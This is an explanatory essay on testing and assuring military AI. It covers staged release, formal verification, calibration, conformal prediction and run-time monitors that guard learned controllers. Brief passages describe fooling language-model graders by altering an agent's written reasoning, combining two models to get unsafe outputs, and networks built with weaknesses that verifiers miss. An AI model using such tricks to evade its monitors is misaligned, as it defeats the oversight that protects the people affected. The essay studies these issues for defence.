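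In adversarial testing, a team acts as the enemy and tries to make the software fail. If the team succeeds, the navy knows that a weakness exists, but if it doesn't, the result is hard to interpret, because 1,000 unsuccessful attempts by one team are not a random sample of what a different opponent would try. They show mainly that any weakness was too hard for this team to find in the time it had.

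### Simulated encounters

By 2020, the self-driving car company Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on real roads and more than 10 billion in simulation, according to Zhao and colleagues. A navy could similarly simulate three million encounters. Simulation also avoids the problem of ground truth, because whoever creates a simulated fishing boat knows what it is.

In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini accepted that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, but they thought the doubt was now whether the simulated test set-up and the program that marks the answers are trustworthy. To check a simulator, the navy can run the same encounters at sea and compare the results. If it completes 3,000 encounters at sea without a failure, it can show that the simulator isn't missing failures that happen more often than about once in 1,000 encounters. It can't rule out rarer failures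 this way, so three million simulated successes alone don't justify claiming a failure rate of one in a million.

Engineers can do better by validating the parts separately. They might compare simulated radar echoes with thousands of measured ones, which gives much more information than a pass or a fail. But a simulator leaves out whatever its makers didn't think of, and the training data often has the same gaps because the same people chose what to include in it.

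### Updates and staged release

An update doesn't always require the navy to repeat all its testing. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much testing a new version of a self-driving car needs after the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99 percent confident, it needs about 19 million miles, and at 80 percent it needs about 170 million, which is more than the original version needed. The figure is higher because the old version had strong direct evidence about its design, while the case for the new one depends on a comparison that has a one in five chance of being wrong.

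For the patrol boat, this means the navy should spend its effort on showing that an update hasn't made anything worse. It can rerun every earlier test, including the cases that previous versions got wrong. But if it uses the same hidden images every month, developers will gradually learn what the images contain from the pass and fail results, and good scores will mean less.

Staged release treats early service as part of the trial. Salako and Muhammad describe it as a way to contain the risk while evidence builds up. After 3,000 clean encounters, an observer with no other evidence can use the formula for a clean record to be 95 percent sure that the next 158 will be clean too, since 3,000/3,158 is 0.95. If each stage keeps to that standard, the navy can add about 5 percent to its total experience per stage and double it in 14 stages. Strong prior evidence would allow larger steps.

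The small steps limit how many boats are at sea when a failure comes and give the navy a chance to stop, but they don't make failure less likely. Over the whole doubling, the chance of at least one failure is still about one half, the same as if the navy had done it in a single step. The protection is also incomplete against an enemy, because an enemy who discovers a weakness while ten boats are on patrol has good reason to keep quiet until there are 500.

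### Agents in the command post

The conditions behind the formula are hardest to meet for agentic AI, which pursues a goal over many steps, chooses its own sources and tools, and keeps a memory. In June 2026, the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which is meant to continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options. The Pentagon promised rigorous testing. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, asked whether current testing methods could support such a promise. They drew 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, identified eight assumptions behind the practices, and concluded that agentic systems weaken all eight.

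One assumption is that repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process. Each step an agent takes depends on the ones before it. Even if each step of a 20-step plan had a 99 percent chance of being right and errors were unrelated, the whole plan would have only an 82 percent chance. In practice, an early mistake tends to cause later ones, and two staffs that give the same system the same problem may get different plans.

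Another assumption is that test evidence stays valid until somebody changes the software. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that maintains a picture of the ships around a naval task group and passes it from one watch to the next, along with its own guesses, which it doesn't mark as guesses. After a month, the agent's memory has changed its behaviour, but the version number is the same, so nothing prompts a new test.

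Sorting cases into classes becomes unreliable too. An agent that reassigns units might move a maintenance team, or it might move the unit protecting the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A tester who files both under "unit reassigned" and samples only one could easily miss the dangerous case. Testers also cannot assume that a system is safe because they have approved each of its parts. In an experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, an attacker got unsafe results 43 percent of the time by combining two models, each of which had complied less than 3 percent of the time on its own.

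Richard and colleagues think a force can still support narrower claims, such as that an agent is fit for one advisory role under stated conditions, or that its results vary from run to run by no more than a measured amount. Testers would examine the agent's whole sequence of steps, not just its final answer. They could also keep a frozen copy of the approved system, feed it some of the live inputs, and see how far the fielded system has drifted from it. A large enough change in behaviour would reopen the approval. Test evidence would have an expiry date and a named owner.

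Some of these methods have their own problems. Language models can grade long records of an agent's work, but in one study, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised a grader's false-positive rate by up to 90 percent. An enemy who could influence the text could exploit this. Richard and colleagues therefore want forces to validate such graders before relying on them, and consider them better suited to sorting cases than to certifying a system.

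### Readiness levels for AI

Browne and Bailey start from the technology readiness levels that the Pentagon already uses, which run from 1, where somebody has observed the basic principles, to 9, where the system has worked in actual operations. They point out that an AI model can reach level 7 with a prototype demonstration in realistic conditions and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. The scale doesn't cover data quality or how well users are prepared.

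The five proposed gates would make such gaps visible. A drone trained on summer pictures would get a low data rating for winter, and a commander would know this before the season began. Under the proposal, an independent team would do the rating, and a single system may need thousands of simulated sorties. But the proposal sets no general pass marks. Whether a 5 percent error rate is good enough does depend on the mission, but that leaves the hardest decision unresolved. An urgently needed system could also go ahead after only partly meeting a criterion, as long as everybody knew about the shortfall.

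Neither proposal reports a trial on a real programme. Richard and colleagues inferred the weaknesses of current testing from published descriptions and about a dozen interviews, and state that they did no empirical testing. They acknowledge that classified programmes may already have filled some of the gaps. Browne and Bailey say that existing tools make their framework feasible, and recommend starting with pilot programmes. Until someone runs a pilot, nobody knows whether a low rating would predict failure in the field.

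### What testing reduces and what it only reveals

Testing reduces uncertainty about a quantity that stays constant during testing, such as how often one version of the software mislabels ferries in the strait by daylight. It does not reduce sensor noise.

Testing can reveal a gap in the training data but not close it. Retraining can close it, but the navy then knows less about the new version's error rate than it knew about the old one's.

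Testing largely cannot cover tricks that an enemy hasn't yet used. A trial can still indicate how much its planners failed to foresee if they leave part of it unscripted and record every encounter that surprised them, including those the software got right. If surprises are as frequent in the last week as in the first, the navy has a reason to keep the boats' operating envelope small, even if it has seen no errors.

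## What formal proofs and confidence estimates can guarantee

A trial covers only the encounters that took place, however long it lasts. A mathematical proof can cover every input in a stated range, including inputs nobody has tried, so it might fill some of the gaps. Engineers can also have the software attach a confidence estimate to each answer, so that an operator knows when to doubt the answer.

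### Proving a property for every input in a range

To verify a neural network formally, engineers write down a range of inputs and a property the output must have. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that no input in the range breaks the property, or to find one that does, which engineers call a counterexample. If P(x) means "x is in the range" and Q(f(x)) means "the network's output is acceptable", the claim to prove is:

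for every x, if P(x) then Q(f(x))

A network with a single neuron is small enough to check by hand. Suppose x is a sensor reading between 0.4 and 0.6, and the network computes

y = max(0, 2x − 1)

z = 1 − 3y

The engineers require z to be positive. The simplest method, interval bounds, follows the whole range through the network one step at a time:

1. x lies in [0.4, 0.6], so 2x − 1 lies in [−0.2, 0.2].
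2. The neuron replaces negative values with 0, so y lies in [0, 0.2].
3. 3y lies in [0, 0.6], so z lies in [0.4, 1].

That proves z is positive for all of the infinitely many readings between 0.4 and 0.6. If the engineers extend the range to 0.7, the property becomes false, because a reading of 0.7 gives z = −0.2. The guarantee holds only for readings below two-thirds.

Interval bounds can also fail to prove a true statement. Suppose a network computes x − x, where x lies in a range 0.2 wide. The answer is always 0, but the method treats the two copies of x as if they could vary separately and returns [−0.2, 0.2]. A verifier can narrow this to [−0.05, 0.05] by splitting the input range into four pieces, each 0.05 wide. Splitting takes little computation with one input, but a small colour photograph has 3,072 inputs, and halving the range of each would produce more than 10^900 pieces.

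Modern verifiers therefore split only where it helps most, and track how each value depends on the inputs. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) points out that verification is NP-complete even for simple networks, so no known method is fast in every case.

### From collision avoidance to image classifiers

The field's oldest test case is a set of 45 small networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network takes five measurements, such as the distance and speed of an approaching aircraft, and chooses one of five pieces of advice. Engineers could write exact rules for the networks. For example, if another aircraft is directly ahead and closing, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". When researchers first checked such rules, in 2017, individual checks took from seconds to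 days, and some never finished.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that by July 2026, three verifiers could settle all 186 checks in under two minutes each, proving 139 of the properties and finding counterexamples to the other 47.

The competition's main track grew from 16 sets of problems in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) to 24 in 2026. The winning tool in 2026, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94 percent. But almost a third of the problems involve tiny sentence classifiers with about 4,000 trained numbers, so the overall rate is a poor guide to how well verifiers handle the kind of network that recognises ships.

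| Network | Trained numbers | Range of inputs | Winner's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Distances, angles and speeds | 139 proved and 47 disproved, of 186 |
| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | Changes to between one pixel and the whole image | 18 proved, of 18 |
| Two small vision transformers, a newer kind of image network | About 70,000 each | Changes of up to 1/255 of the brightness scale in every pixel | 123 proved, of 200 |
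| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Small changes to every pixel | 36 disproved, of 45 |

Difficulty depends on the network's design and how much the inputs may vary, as well as its size. The winner had less trouble with the largest network in the table than with the transformers, which are about 2,000 times smaller. The transformer problems were harder partly because their designers had removed the easy ones.

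The traffic-sign result is useful to a developer even though the winner proved nothing. The best of these classifiers reads 96 percent of German test signs correctly, but a verifier still found small changes that made such networks fail. A test team could likewise use a verifier to look for weaknesses in the patrol boat's software.

Engineers can train a network so that proofs are easier to find, but this makes the network less accurate. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, one such classifier labels 84 percent of images correctly. For 66 percent of images, the label is correct and a verifier could prove that it stays the same even if every pixel changes by up to 2/255. For a similar classifier and changes of up to 8/255, the figures are 57 and 35 percent. A navy would have to decide how much accuracy to give up for more proofs.

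Verifiers are also programs and have bugs of their own. The organisers recorded 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from the tool in fourth place, and one from the winner. They can't catch every mistake, because they accept a claimed proof unless another tool finds a counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. These proofs may be correct, but the problems' designers had already removed the images for which they could find a counterexample, so a program that always answered "proved" would have earned the same score.

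### Stable labels and lawful targets

Most of the image problems concern local robustness, which means that small changes to an input cause only small changes to the output. For the patrol boat, engineers might take a picture of a ferry, let every pixel vary by up to 1/255 of the brightness scale, and prove that the label remains "ferry". This would rule out attacks on that picture that rely on changes this small, which a person would not notice.

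If the software labels a picture of a ferry "hostile", a verifier might prove that no small change to the picture would change the label. The proof would not show that the label was right.

The changes are also tiny compared with those at sea, where a swell can raise and lower a patrol boat's camera by metres. In one of the competition's problem sets, the camera may move by 0.01 millimetres or turn by 0.00025 degrees. The winner settled 99 of the 100 problems in that set.

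Engineers usually cannot prove something about every image the boat will encounter because, as Cordeiro and colleagues explain, that set has no precise definition. Instead, they commonly prove it for a small region around each training image. Images of an unfamiliar type of fishing boat fall outside all of those regions, so the proofs do not apply to them.

One way to cover bigger changes is to use a second network to generate realistic variations of an image. The verifier then checks every variation the generator can produce. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) takes this approach and acknowledges that the guarantee is only as good as the generator. Checking a broader range of images can reveal failures that a basic check misses. In *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), driving networks satisfied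 all five requirements in the basic check, but one network failed one of them when the check also covered altered images.

No generator can close the specification gap, the difference between what engineers can write down for a verifier and what they want the system to do. For example, if minelayers and fishing boats look the same from a mile away, a proof about pixels can't establish which is which, because the pixels don't show what makes a vessel a lawful target.

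Formal proof suits steering much better than recognition. A navy could require that the rudder never turns the boat towards a vessel within 200 metres on a crossing course, and a verifier can handle this rule because distances and courses are numbers. The winner settled all 80 problems about whether a network could keep a small drone stable, proving 68 and disproving 12. But these proofs concern a simplified mathematical model of the drone, and engineers have to show separately that the real one behaves like the model.

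### From the verified network to the working boat

The network is only part of the boat's software. Other code resizes the camera's pictures before the network receives them and acts on the label afterward. Cordeiro and colleagues divide the full argument into three proofs. The first shows that the network has the specified property, the second that this property still means what the engineers intended once they translate it from the network's numbers back into real quantities, and the third that the rest of the program then behaves safely. Most verifiers cover only the first.

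The network on the boat may also differ from the one in the proof. Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while computers round after each step, and the result can depend on the order in which a chip adds numbers. Researchers have found inputs that break "proved" properties for this reason, and have built networks with hidden weaknesses that such verifiers cannot detect. In the hand-worked example, z never falls below 0.4, so rounding is harmless, but it could break a property that holds by only a ten-millionth. Some verifiers account for rounding, and a navy that wanted to rely on a proof would need a verifier that matched the boat's hardware.

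### What AI-written proofs change

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. No person could have read it in a day, but Lean's own checker accepted all 175,187 parts within hours, as Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

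People still had to check that the proof was of the right statement. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts had carefully vetted the statement in Lean's mathematical library, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. If the statement had contained a mistake, the checkers would have accepted a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

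AI is greatly reducing the labour of proving, including for neural networks. Vibecheck, the verifier that came second in the 2026 competition, was built in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It settled 3,108 problems, and the organisers recorded no incorrect answers. Trust in proof checkers may also improve. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* how AI models became very good at finding bugs in these checkers during 2026, which prompted him to write one that comes with its own proof of correctness.

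A navy could therefore expect proofs for more of the boat's ordinary software, including the monitors that supervise its learned components. But most of the properties were false for the traffic-sign networks, and even a better prover cannot prove a false property, so in such cases the developers need a better network.

Making proofs easier to produce doesn't settle what to prove. Mathematicians could state the Riemann hypothesis exactly without being able to prove it, but nobody has an exact definition of "hostile vessel". The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) notes that people still have to specify what military software should do, and that many engineers find formal specifications hard to write. An AI model could draft them, but the drafts can be wrong in ways that look reasonable. For example, engineers might well prove that the gun never fires at a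 vessel labelled "ferry", but that proof wouldn't protect a ferry that the system had mislabelled "hostile".

### Calibration

Where no proof is available, an operator may have to rely on the software's confidence. Recognition software usually gives each label a score between 0 and 1, and people naturally read 0.9 as a 90 percent chance of being right. That reading is correct only if the software is calibrated, which means that among all answers with a score of s, a share s are right:

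P(answer is right | score = s) = s

If the software gives 1,000 vessels a score of 0.9 and identifies only 700 of them correctly, it is overconfident. Engineers can often correct this by using new labelled images to rescale the scores, without retraining the network.

A calibrated score can still be useless. If 5 percent of vessels are hostile and the software gives every vessel a 5 percent chance of being hostile, its scores are perfectly calibrated but don't distinguish hostile vessels from the others.

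The mix of traffic affects calibration, just as it affected Trumbull's weapon that mistook school buses for armoured vehicles. Suppose engineers calibrated the software on data in which one vessel in ten was hostile, and a score of 0.9 for "hostile" was right 90 percent of the time. An image with that score raised the odds that the vessel was hostile from 1:9 to 9:1, a factor of 81. If only one vessel in a hundred is hostile where the boat now patrols, the same image raises the odds from 1:99 to 81:99, so a score of 0.9 is right only 45 percent of the time.

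### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A classifier gives some label to every image, however strange. Engineers can add a detector that compares the network's internal numbers for a new image with those for the training images and flags the image if the difference is too large.

Setting the threshold involves a trade-off between missed detections and false alarms. Suppose a boat meets 100 vessels a day, of which 5 are of unfamiliar kinds, and the detector flags 90 percent of the unfamiliar vessels and 5 percent of the familiar ones. It will raise about nine alarms a day, half of them false, and miss about one unfamiliar vessel every two days. That may be tolerable if a sailor only has to take a second look after each alarm. With 500 boats, sailors would have more than 4,500 alarms to check each day.

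The 90 percent figure comes from unfamiliar vessels that testers thought to include, so it may not hold for others. The detector also cannot help with a minelayer that looks like an ordinary fishing boat, because nothing in the picture is unfamiliar.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction goes further than a score, because it comes with a theorem. Instead of a single label, the software returns a set of labels, and the theorem gives the chance that the set includes the correct one. It works like this:

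1. Engineers set aside 999 labelled images that played no part in training.
2. For each image, they calculate how badly the software did, for example as 1 minus the score it gave the correct label.
3. They sort the 999 results from best to worst and take the 950th as the threshold.
4. For each new image, the software returns every label whose result would be no worse than the threshold.

For a clear picture the set may be just "fishing boat", and for a blurred one "fishing boat or hostile", which tells a sailor to look again. If X is the new image, Y its correct label, C(X) the set and α the tolerated error rate, here 5 percent, then

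P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

With n images set aside, the threshold is result number (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. If the new image is the same sort of image as the other 999, its result is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 1,000th, so it has at least a 95 percent chance of being among the best 950. The theorem holds even for a bad classifier, which returns larger sets.

This assumes that the calibration data and the new data are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 1,000 images is equally likely. Images from a summer trial and a winter patrol are not exchangeable, and neither are images from before and after an enemy changes its camouflage. Some network verifiers, including NNV, use conformal methods on networks too large for exact proof. NNV's developers acknowledge in the competition report that these methods give "only probabilistic guarantees".

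Even when the assumption holds, the 95 percent is an average over all vessels. Suppose the boat meets 1,000 vessels and 50 of them are attack craft:

| Kind of vessel | Number | Sets that include the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Ferries, fishing boats and other civilian vessels | 950 | 950 |
| Attack craft | 50 | 0 |
| All vessels | 1,000 | 950, or 95 percent |

The software achieves 95 percent coverage while missing every attack craft. The errors could instead fall on civilian vessels. If 10 of 1,000 vessels are attack craft, the software could return "hostile" as the only label for all 10 and for 50 ferries, and be right about the other 940. Coverage would still be 95 percent, but five out of six vessels it calls hostile would be ferries.

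Engineers can reduce the problem by setting a separate threshold for each class, which gives attack craft their own 95 percent guarantee. This requires at least 19 labelled pictures of attack craft, or 99 for a 99 percent guarantee. With fewer, the software can meet the guarantee only by including "attack craft" in every set. The new guarantee is also an average, across all pictures of attack craft, so the misses may all occur in fog.

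### A military standard for uncertainty

Reed (2023), a US Air Force major, proposes in *Uncertainty Quantification* that the Pentagon require every piece of information in its digital systems to carry a measure of uncertainty as metadata. Later systems could then combine the uncertainties, and commanders could set limits on what a machine may do alone. In one example, a model matches infrared readings to objects in space. If its certainty is above 95 percent, the system updates the official catalogue automatically. Between 75 and 95 percent, the system searches signals intelligence for a match or refers the case to a person.

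For physical measurements, combining uncertainties is routine. If y = f(x₁, …, xₙ) and the errors uᵢ are small and unrelated, the usual formula is

u(y)² = Σ (∂f/∂xᵢ)² uᵢ²

Suppose a vessel is 1,000 metres away, give or take 50, and approaches at 10 metres a second, give or take 1. It will arrive in 100 seconds, give or take about 11.

The formula works less well for learned components. A label such as "hostile" can stay the same as the picture changes and then switch abruptly, so the derivatives in the formula provide little information. Errors are also often related, since one false identity broadcast can cause errors in several systems at once.

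Reed acknowledges many of the difficulties. The uncertainties are mostly unavailable today and costly to obtain, and many statistical methods for estimating them are acceptable. In very complex systems, the combined uncertainty may approach 100 percent and be of no use to a commander. People also misread probabilities, even well-calibrated ones, although Reed cites an analysis in which showing uncertainty to operators of uncrewed vehicles improved the team's performance.

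The proposal is still useful for record-keeping, because an engineer could trace a doubtful conclusion back to the sensor or model that contributed most of the doubt. Its weak point is the threshold. A radar's measured error and a classifier's score in unfamiliar waters might both appear as "95 percent", though only the radar's figure deserves much trust. A useful standard would also have to record the method and data behind each number and the date it was last checked. The consequences of errors matter too. If 1,000 automatic updates are each 97 percent certain and the scores are calibrated, about 30 will be wrong. Analysts can correct those errors in a catalogue, but they could not undo 30 wrong decisions to fire.

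### DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began its Assured Autonomy programme in 2017 to develop ways of checking learned components before and during use. In a January 2020 statement that Reed quotes, the agency still judged that current systems "lack the necessary mathematical framework" for assurance, and that this impeded their broad use in critical defence roles.

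One project the programme supported examined an experimental Boeing system that steers a taxiing aircraft with a camera and a neural network. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, used a flight simulator to search for conditions that made the system fail, and found some in which the aircraft strayed far from the centreline or left the runway. They traced the causes and retrained the network, which eliminated several of the failures. This result is valuable, but the researchers did not prove that they had found every failure, so others may have remained.

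Verifiers have since made progress on a similar task. The 2026 competition included 60 problems about another taxiing network, combined with a generator that produces images of the runway from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers representing the surroundings. Nine tools settled all 60. Their proofs hold for every image the generator can produce, so they don't cover snowy runways if the generator can't produce images of snow.

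## Whether guardrails can contain an unverified component

The proofs for the taxiing network may not cover snow, but the aircraft would still be safe in snow if something else reliably stopped it before it left the runway. Engineers who can't show that a learned component will always be right can instead limit what it can do. A limit enforced from outside the component is commonly called a guardrail.

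The word "guardrail" may suggest more protection than an AI guardrail can provide. The University of York's *New white paper* (2024), which introduces a paper on AI guardrails, asks whether the idea is too simplistic and looks to safety engineering for more specific ways to control risk. A steel barrier on a mountain road needs no power and is in place before the car arrives, but a guardrail for a patrol boat is usually more software. That software has to measure where the boat is, detect that something is about to go wrong, and correct it in time, and it can fail at any of those steps.

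### A monitor, a switch and a fallback

Safety engineers have a more specific design, called run-time assurance, in which a simple, trusted monitor checks a complex controller during operation and can override it. Aviation has had a standard for it since 2017. The current version, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), is mainly for uncrewed aircraft, but the same parts would work on a boat that has to stay inside a marked area (a geofence):

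1. The learned controller proposes a course and speed.
2. An input manager checks the sensor data. It rejects impossible values, such as a heading of 400 degrees, and compares the sensors with one another.
3. A safety monitor uses the checked data to work out whether the boat is about to leave its area.
4. If the boat is safe, a switch passes the controller's command to the engine and rudder. If not, the switch passes on commands from a recovery function, such as a plain autopilot that turns the boat back.
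5. Once the boat is well inside its area, the monitor can return control to the learned controller.

The design descends from the Simplex architecture of the 1990s, in which a decision module switches from an advanced controller to a simpler baseline controller. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) explains that in the original scheme, engineers certify the decision module and the baseline controller in advance. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues proved that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the baseline controller. In one of their case studies, neural networks steering groups of F-16 aircraft occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the architecture prevented every collision.

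The monitor doesn't depend on how the learned controller works, so a navy can retrain the controller without repeating the safety work. That would reduce the testing burden of frequent updates. But ASTM warns designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a badly designed controller. If the monitor has to turn the boat back every ten minutes, the boat may be safe but can't patrol effectively.

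### Acting before it is too late

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes states in which a vehicle obeys a rule now from states in which it can go on obeying it. In the paper's example, a car that is two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour hasn't hit the wall yet, but nothing can now prevent the crash. A monitor has to keep the vehicle in the smaller set of states, where it can go on obeying the rule.

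For the patrol boat, the difference is mostly stopping distance. If the boat moves at speed v, the monitor and engine take t seconds to respond, and the boat then slows at a steady rate a, it needs

d = vt + v² / 2a

With a delay of 2 seconds and a deceleration of 0.5 metres per second squared, a boat moving at 10 metres a second needs 120 metres to stop. At 20 metres a second it needs 440. The monitor therefore has to act well before the boat reaches the edge of its permitted area, and the faster the boat goes, the more of that area it loses to this margin.

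Stopping may not be enough, either. Unlike a parked car, a stopped boat drifts, so its fallback has to hold position under power. Aircraft that can't hover can't stop in midair, so some fall back to flying a safe circle instead.

ASTM also requires designers to work out the conditions in which the protection applies. In those conditions, the monitor must be able to detect the danger and at least one recovery function must be able to deal with it. If engineers have shown that the boat's fallback autopilot works in waves of up to two metres, the protection does not cover higher waves, however good the monitor is.

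### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and the F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The US Air Force had begun installing the system less than two years earlier. The unverified controller here was the human pilot, and ASTM's own example also classes the pilot as an "unassured function".

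According to Hobbs and colleagues, the system's designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. Pilots can interrupt the manoeuvre or turn the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up", in which the aircraft pulled up for no reason, would probably make pilots switch it off. To find out how late the system could act, engineers had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they became uncomfortable. The engineers chose to have the system act within the last 1.5 seconds before recovery became impossible, by which time an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

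The system has two advantages that a monitor for a weapon may lack: mountains don't move, and the aircraft carries a terrain map that doesn't depend on what the pilot sees.

### Guarding the learned part or improving it

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), computer scientists Robin Bloomfield of City, University of London and John Rushby of the research institute SRI distinguish two approaches. The "dependability perspective" puts as little trust as possible in the learned part and guards it with simpler systems. The "trustworthiness perspective" tries to make the learned part itself deserve trust through careful training, testing and internal restrictions. They see a spectrum between the two and work near the dependability end.

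Bloomfield and Rushby's case for guarding starts from how engineers justify very low failure rates for conventional systems. Testing alone isn't enough, so engineers also rely on a near-complete understanding of how the system works, which nobody has for a large neural network. A guard can be simple enough to understand that well. Engineers already take much the same approach when they use commercial software of uncertain origin inside critical equipment. Bloomfield and Rushby welcome work that makes AI more reliable, but object that people who claim assurance for it often fail to assess realistically how much harm it could do and therefore how much confidence is needed.

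One reason to improve learned components is that many guards depend on them. A geofence needs only the vehicle's position, which conventional equipment can supply. But a self-driving car's guard may need pedestrians' locations, which usually come from learned perception. If the perception software misses a pedestrian, the guard checks the planned route against data that omits the pedestrian and detects no problem.

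In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" and never correctly predicted her path. A guardrail that used the same classifications would have had the same trouble. A cruder guardrail that braked for any obstacle might have done better.

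Crude guards have drawbacks, however. Bloomfield and Rushby's shorter *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024) notes that emergency braking can trigger unnecessarily, brake harder than it needs to, or cause a rear-end collision. Better perception could detect the danger sooner and allow a gentler response. A guard also can't make a system good at its job. For example, a patrol boat can overlook an attack craft without breaking any limit the guard enforces.

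Bloomfield and Rushby would combine the two approaches in layers, as nuclear power stations do. A station has a control system for normal running, a limitation system that keeps the plant within safe bounds, and a shutdown system that engineers have assured to a very high standard. For a car, the middle layer could use learned perception. If the main system classified an object as a cardboard box and planned to drive over it, the middle layer could change lanes "just in case", so that the emergency brake did not have to act. The safety claim would depend on the brake, and the middle layer would only have to make hard braking rare.

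### Errors that get past both

The protection a monitor adds depends heavily on whether it fails at the same moments as the controller. Take a controller that makes a dangerous error in one decision out of 100, and a monitor that misses one such error in 1,000. If the two failures are unrelated, a dangerous error gets through once in 100,000 decisions:

0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

Now let a tenth of the controller's errors have a cause that also makes the monitor miss them. Fog, for example, might spoil the images that both of them use. Those errors all get through, along with one in 1,000 of the rest:

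0.01 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001) ≈ 0.001

That is about one in 1,000, a hundred times worse. Even a small shared cause outweighs the monitor's own failure rate:

| Share of errors with a cause that also defeats the monitor | Dangerous errors that get through |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.1 percent | 1 in 50,000 |
| 1 percent | 1 in 9,100 |
| 10 percent | 1 in 991 |

Making the monitor better at catching ordinary errors barely helps in the last case. If it missed only one in 10,000 of them, the overall rate would go from one in 991 to one in 999. Cutting the shared causes from 10 percent to 1 percent would make the system nine times safer. A navy with money for one improvement should therefore usually spend it on a different kind of sensor for the monitor rather than a better version of the same one.

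Bloomfield and Rushby similarly warn against multiplying failure rates, reasoning they call "simplistic". If two systems each fail once in 10,000 demands and their failures are independent, both would fail together once in 100 million. But some situations are hard for any system to interpret, and engineers have no feasible way to show that two systems won't both fail in them.

Engineers can still gain modest confidence in the monitor. By the sample-size formula for clean trials, a navy that wants to be 95 percent sure that the monitor misses no more than one error in 100 has to see it catch 299 errors in a row. A controller that makes 100 decisions a day and errs once in 100 would produce that many errors in about ten months. The navy could then defend an overall rate of about one uncaught error in 10,000 decisions. To defend a rate of one in 100,000, it would need to see the monitor catch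 2,995 errors in a row, which would take more than eight years. Engineers can speed this up by deliberately feeding the monitor faulty commands, but errors inserted in clear weather don't test how the monitor performs in fog.

### What a monitor can check for itself

The calculation favours limits that the monitor can check without the recognition software.

| Limit on the patrol boat | What the monitor needs | Does it depend on recognising vessels? |
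|---|---|---|
| Stay inside the marked area | Position | No |
| Return after six hours | A clock | No |
| Keep below 10 metres a second | A speed sensor | No |
| Fire only with a sailor's authorisation | A valid coded message | No |
| Stay 200 metres from other vessels | Radar range | Partly, since a small wooden boat returns a weak echo |
| Never fire on a civilian vessel | The vessel's true identity | Yes |

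The last limit matters most to the ferry's passengers, but it is the hardest for a monitor to enforce. The monitor can check that a vessel is labelled "hostile", but if the label is wrong, it will apply the rule correctly to the wrong vessel. Authorisation is easier to check, but a valid message doesn't show that the sailor had good reason to approve the shot.

In *Why military autonomy should think like a brain, not a black box* (September 2026), the arms company BAE Systems describes a "deterministic layer" that it claims would check every action a machine proposes against rules of engagement, human authorisation, safety policies, geofences and operational boundaries. The check would happen before the machine acted, whichever part of the software had proposed the action. The article begins with a team of drones that finds a target, plans a strike and then stops, because the next decision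 belongs to a person. It offers no test results.

A deterministic program always produces the same output from the same inputs, which makes it much easier to test and prove correct than a neural network, but this doesn't make the inputs correct. A deterministic guardrail is well suited to enforcing geofences and checking authorisation. Rules of engagement, however, usually depend on who or what the target is, so the guardrail would have to rely on the recognition software to identify the target and would be affected by any mistakes it made.

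#### Stating what a system must never do

Someone has to write down a system's limits before anyone can build a monitor to enforce them. In *Managing the Development and Integration of AI-Based Mission Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, Fasano and Silva (2026) argue that American defence programmes do this badly, with requirements that mostly describe what a system shall do. They want programmes to give equal standing to "negative requirements", which state what a system shall not do under any conditions. Each negative requirement would trace back to a specific hazard, law or policy.

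The thesis proposes putting these prohibitions in a separate piece of software, a "sidecar", that runs beside the mission software and blocks forbidden actions. Ideally a different contractor would build it, so that the firm trying to improve the vehicle's performance could not also relax its limits. The navy could retrain the mission software as often as it liked, but would have to test each version against the same prohibitions. The thesis concentrates on undersea vehicles, which often can't contact an operator, so any human judgement has to go into the software before the vehicles leave port.

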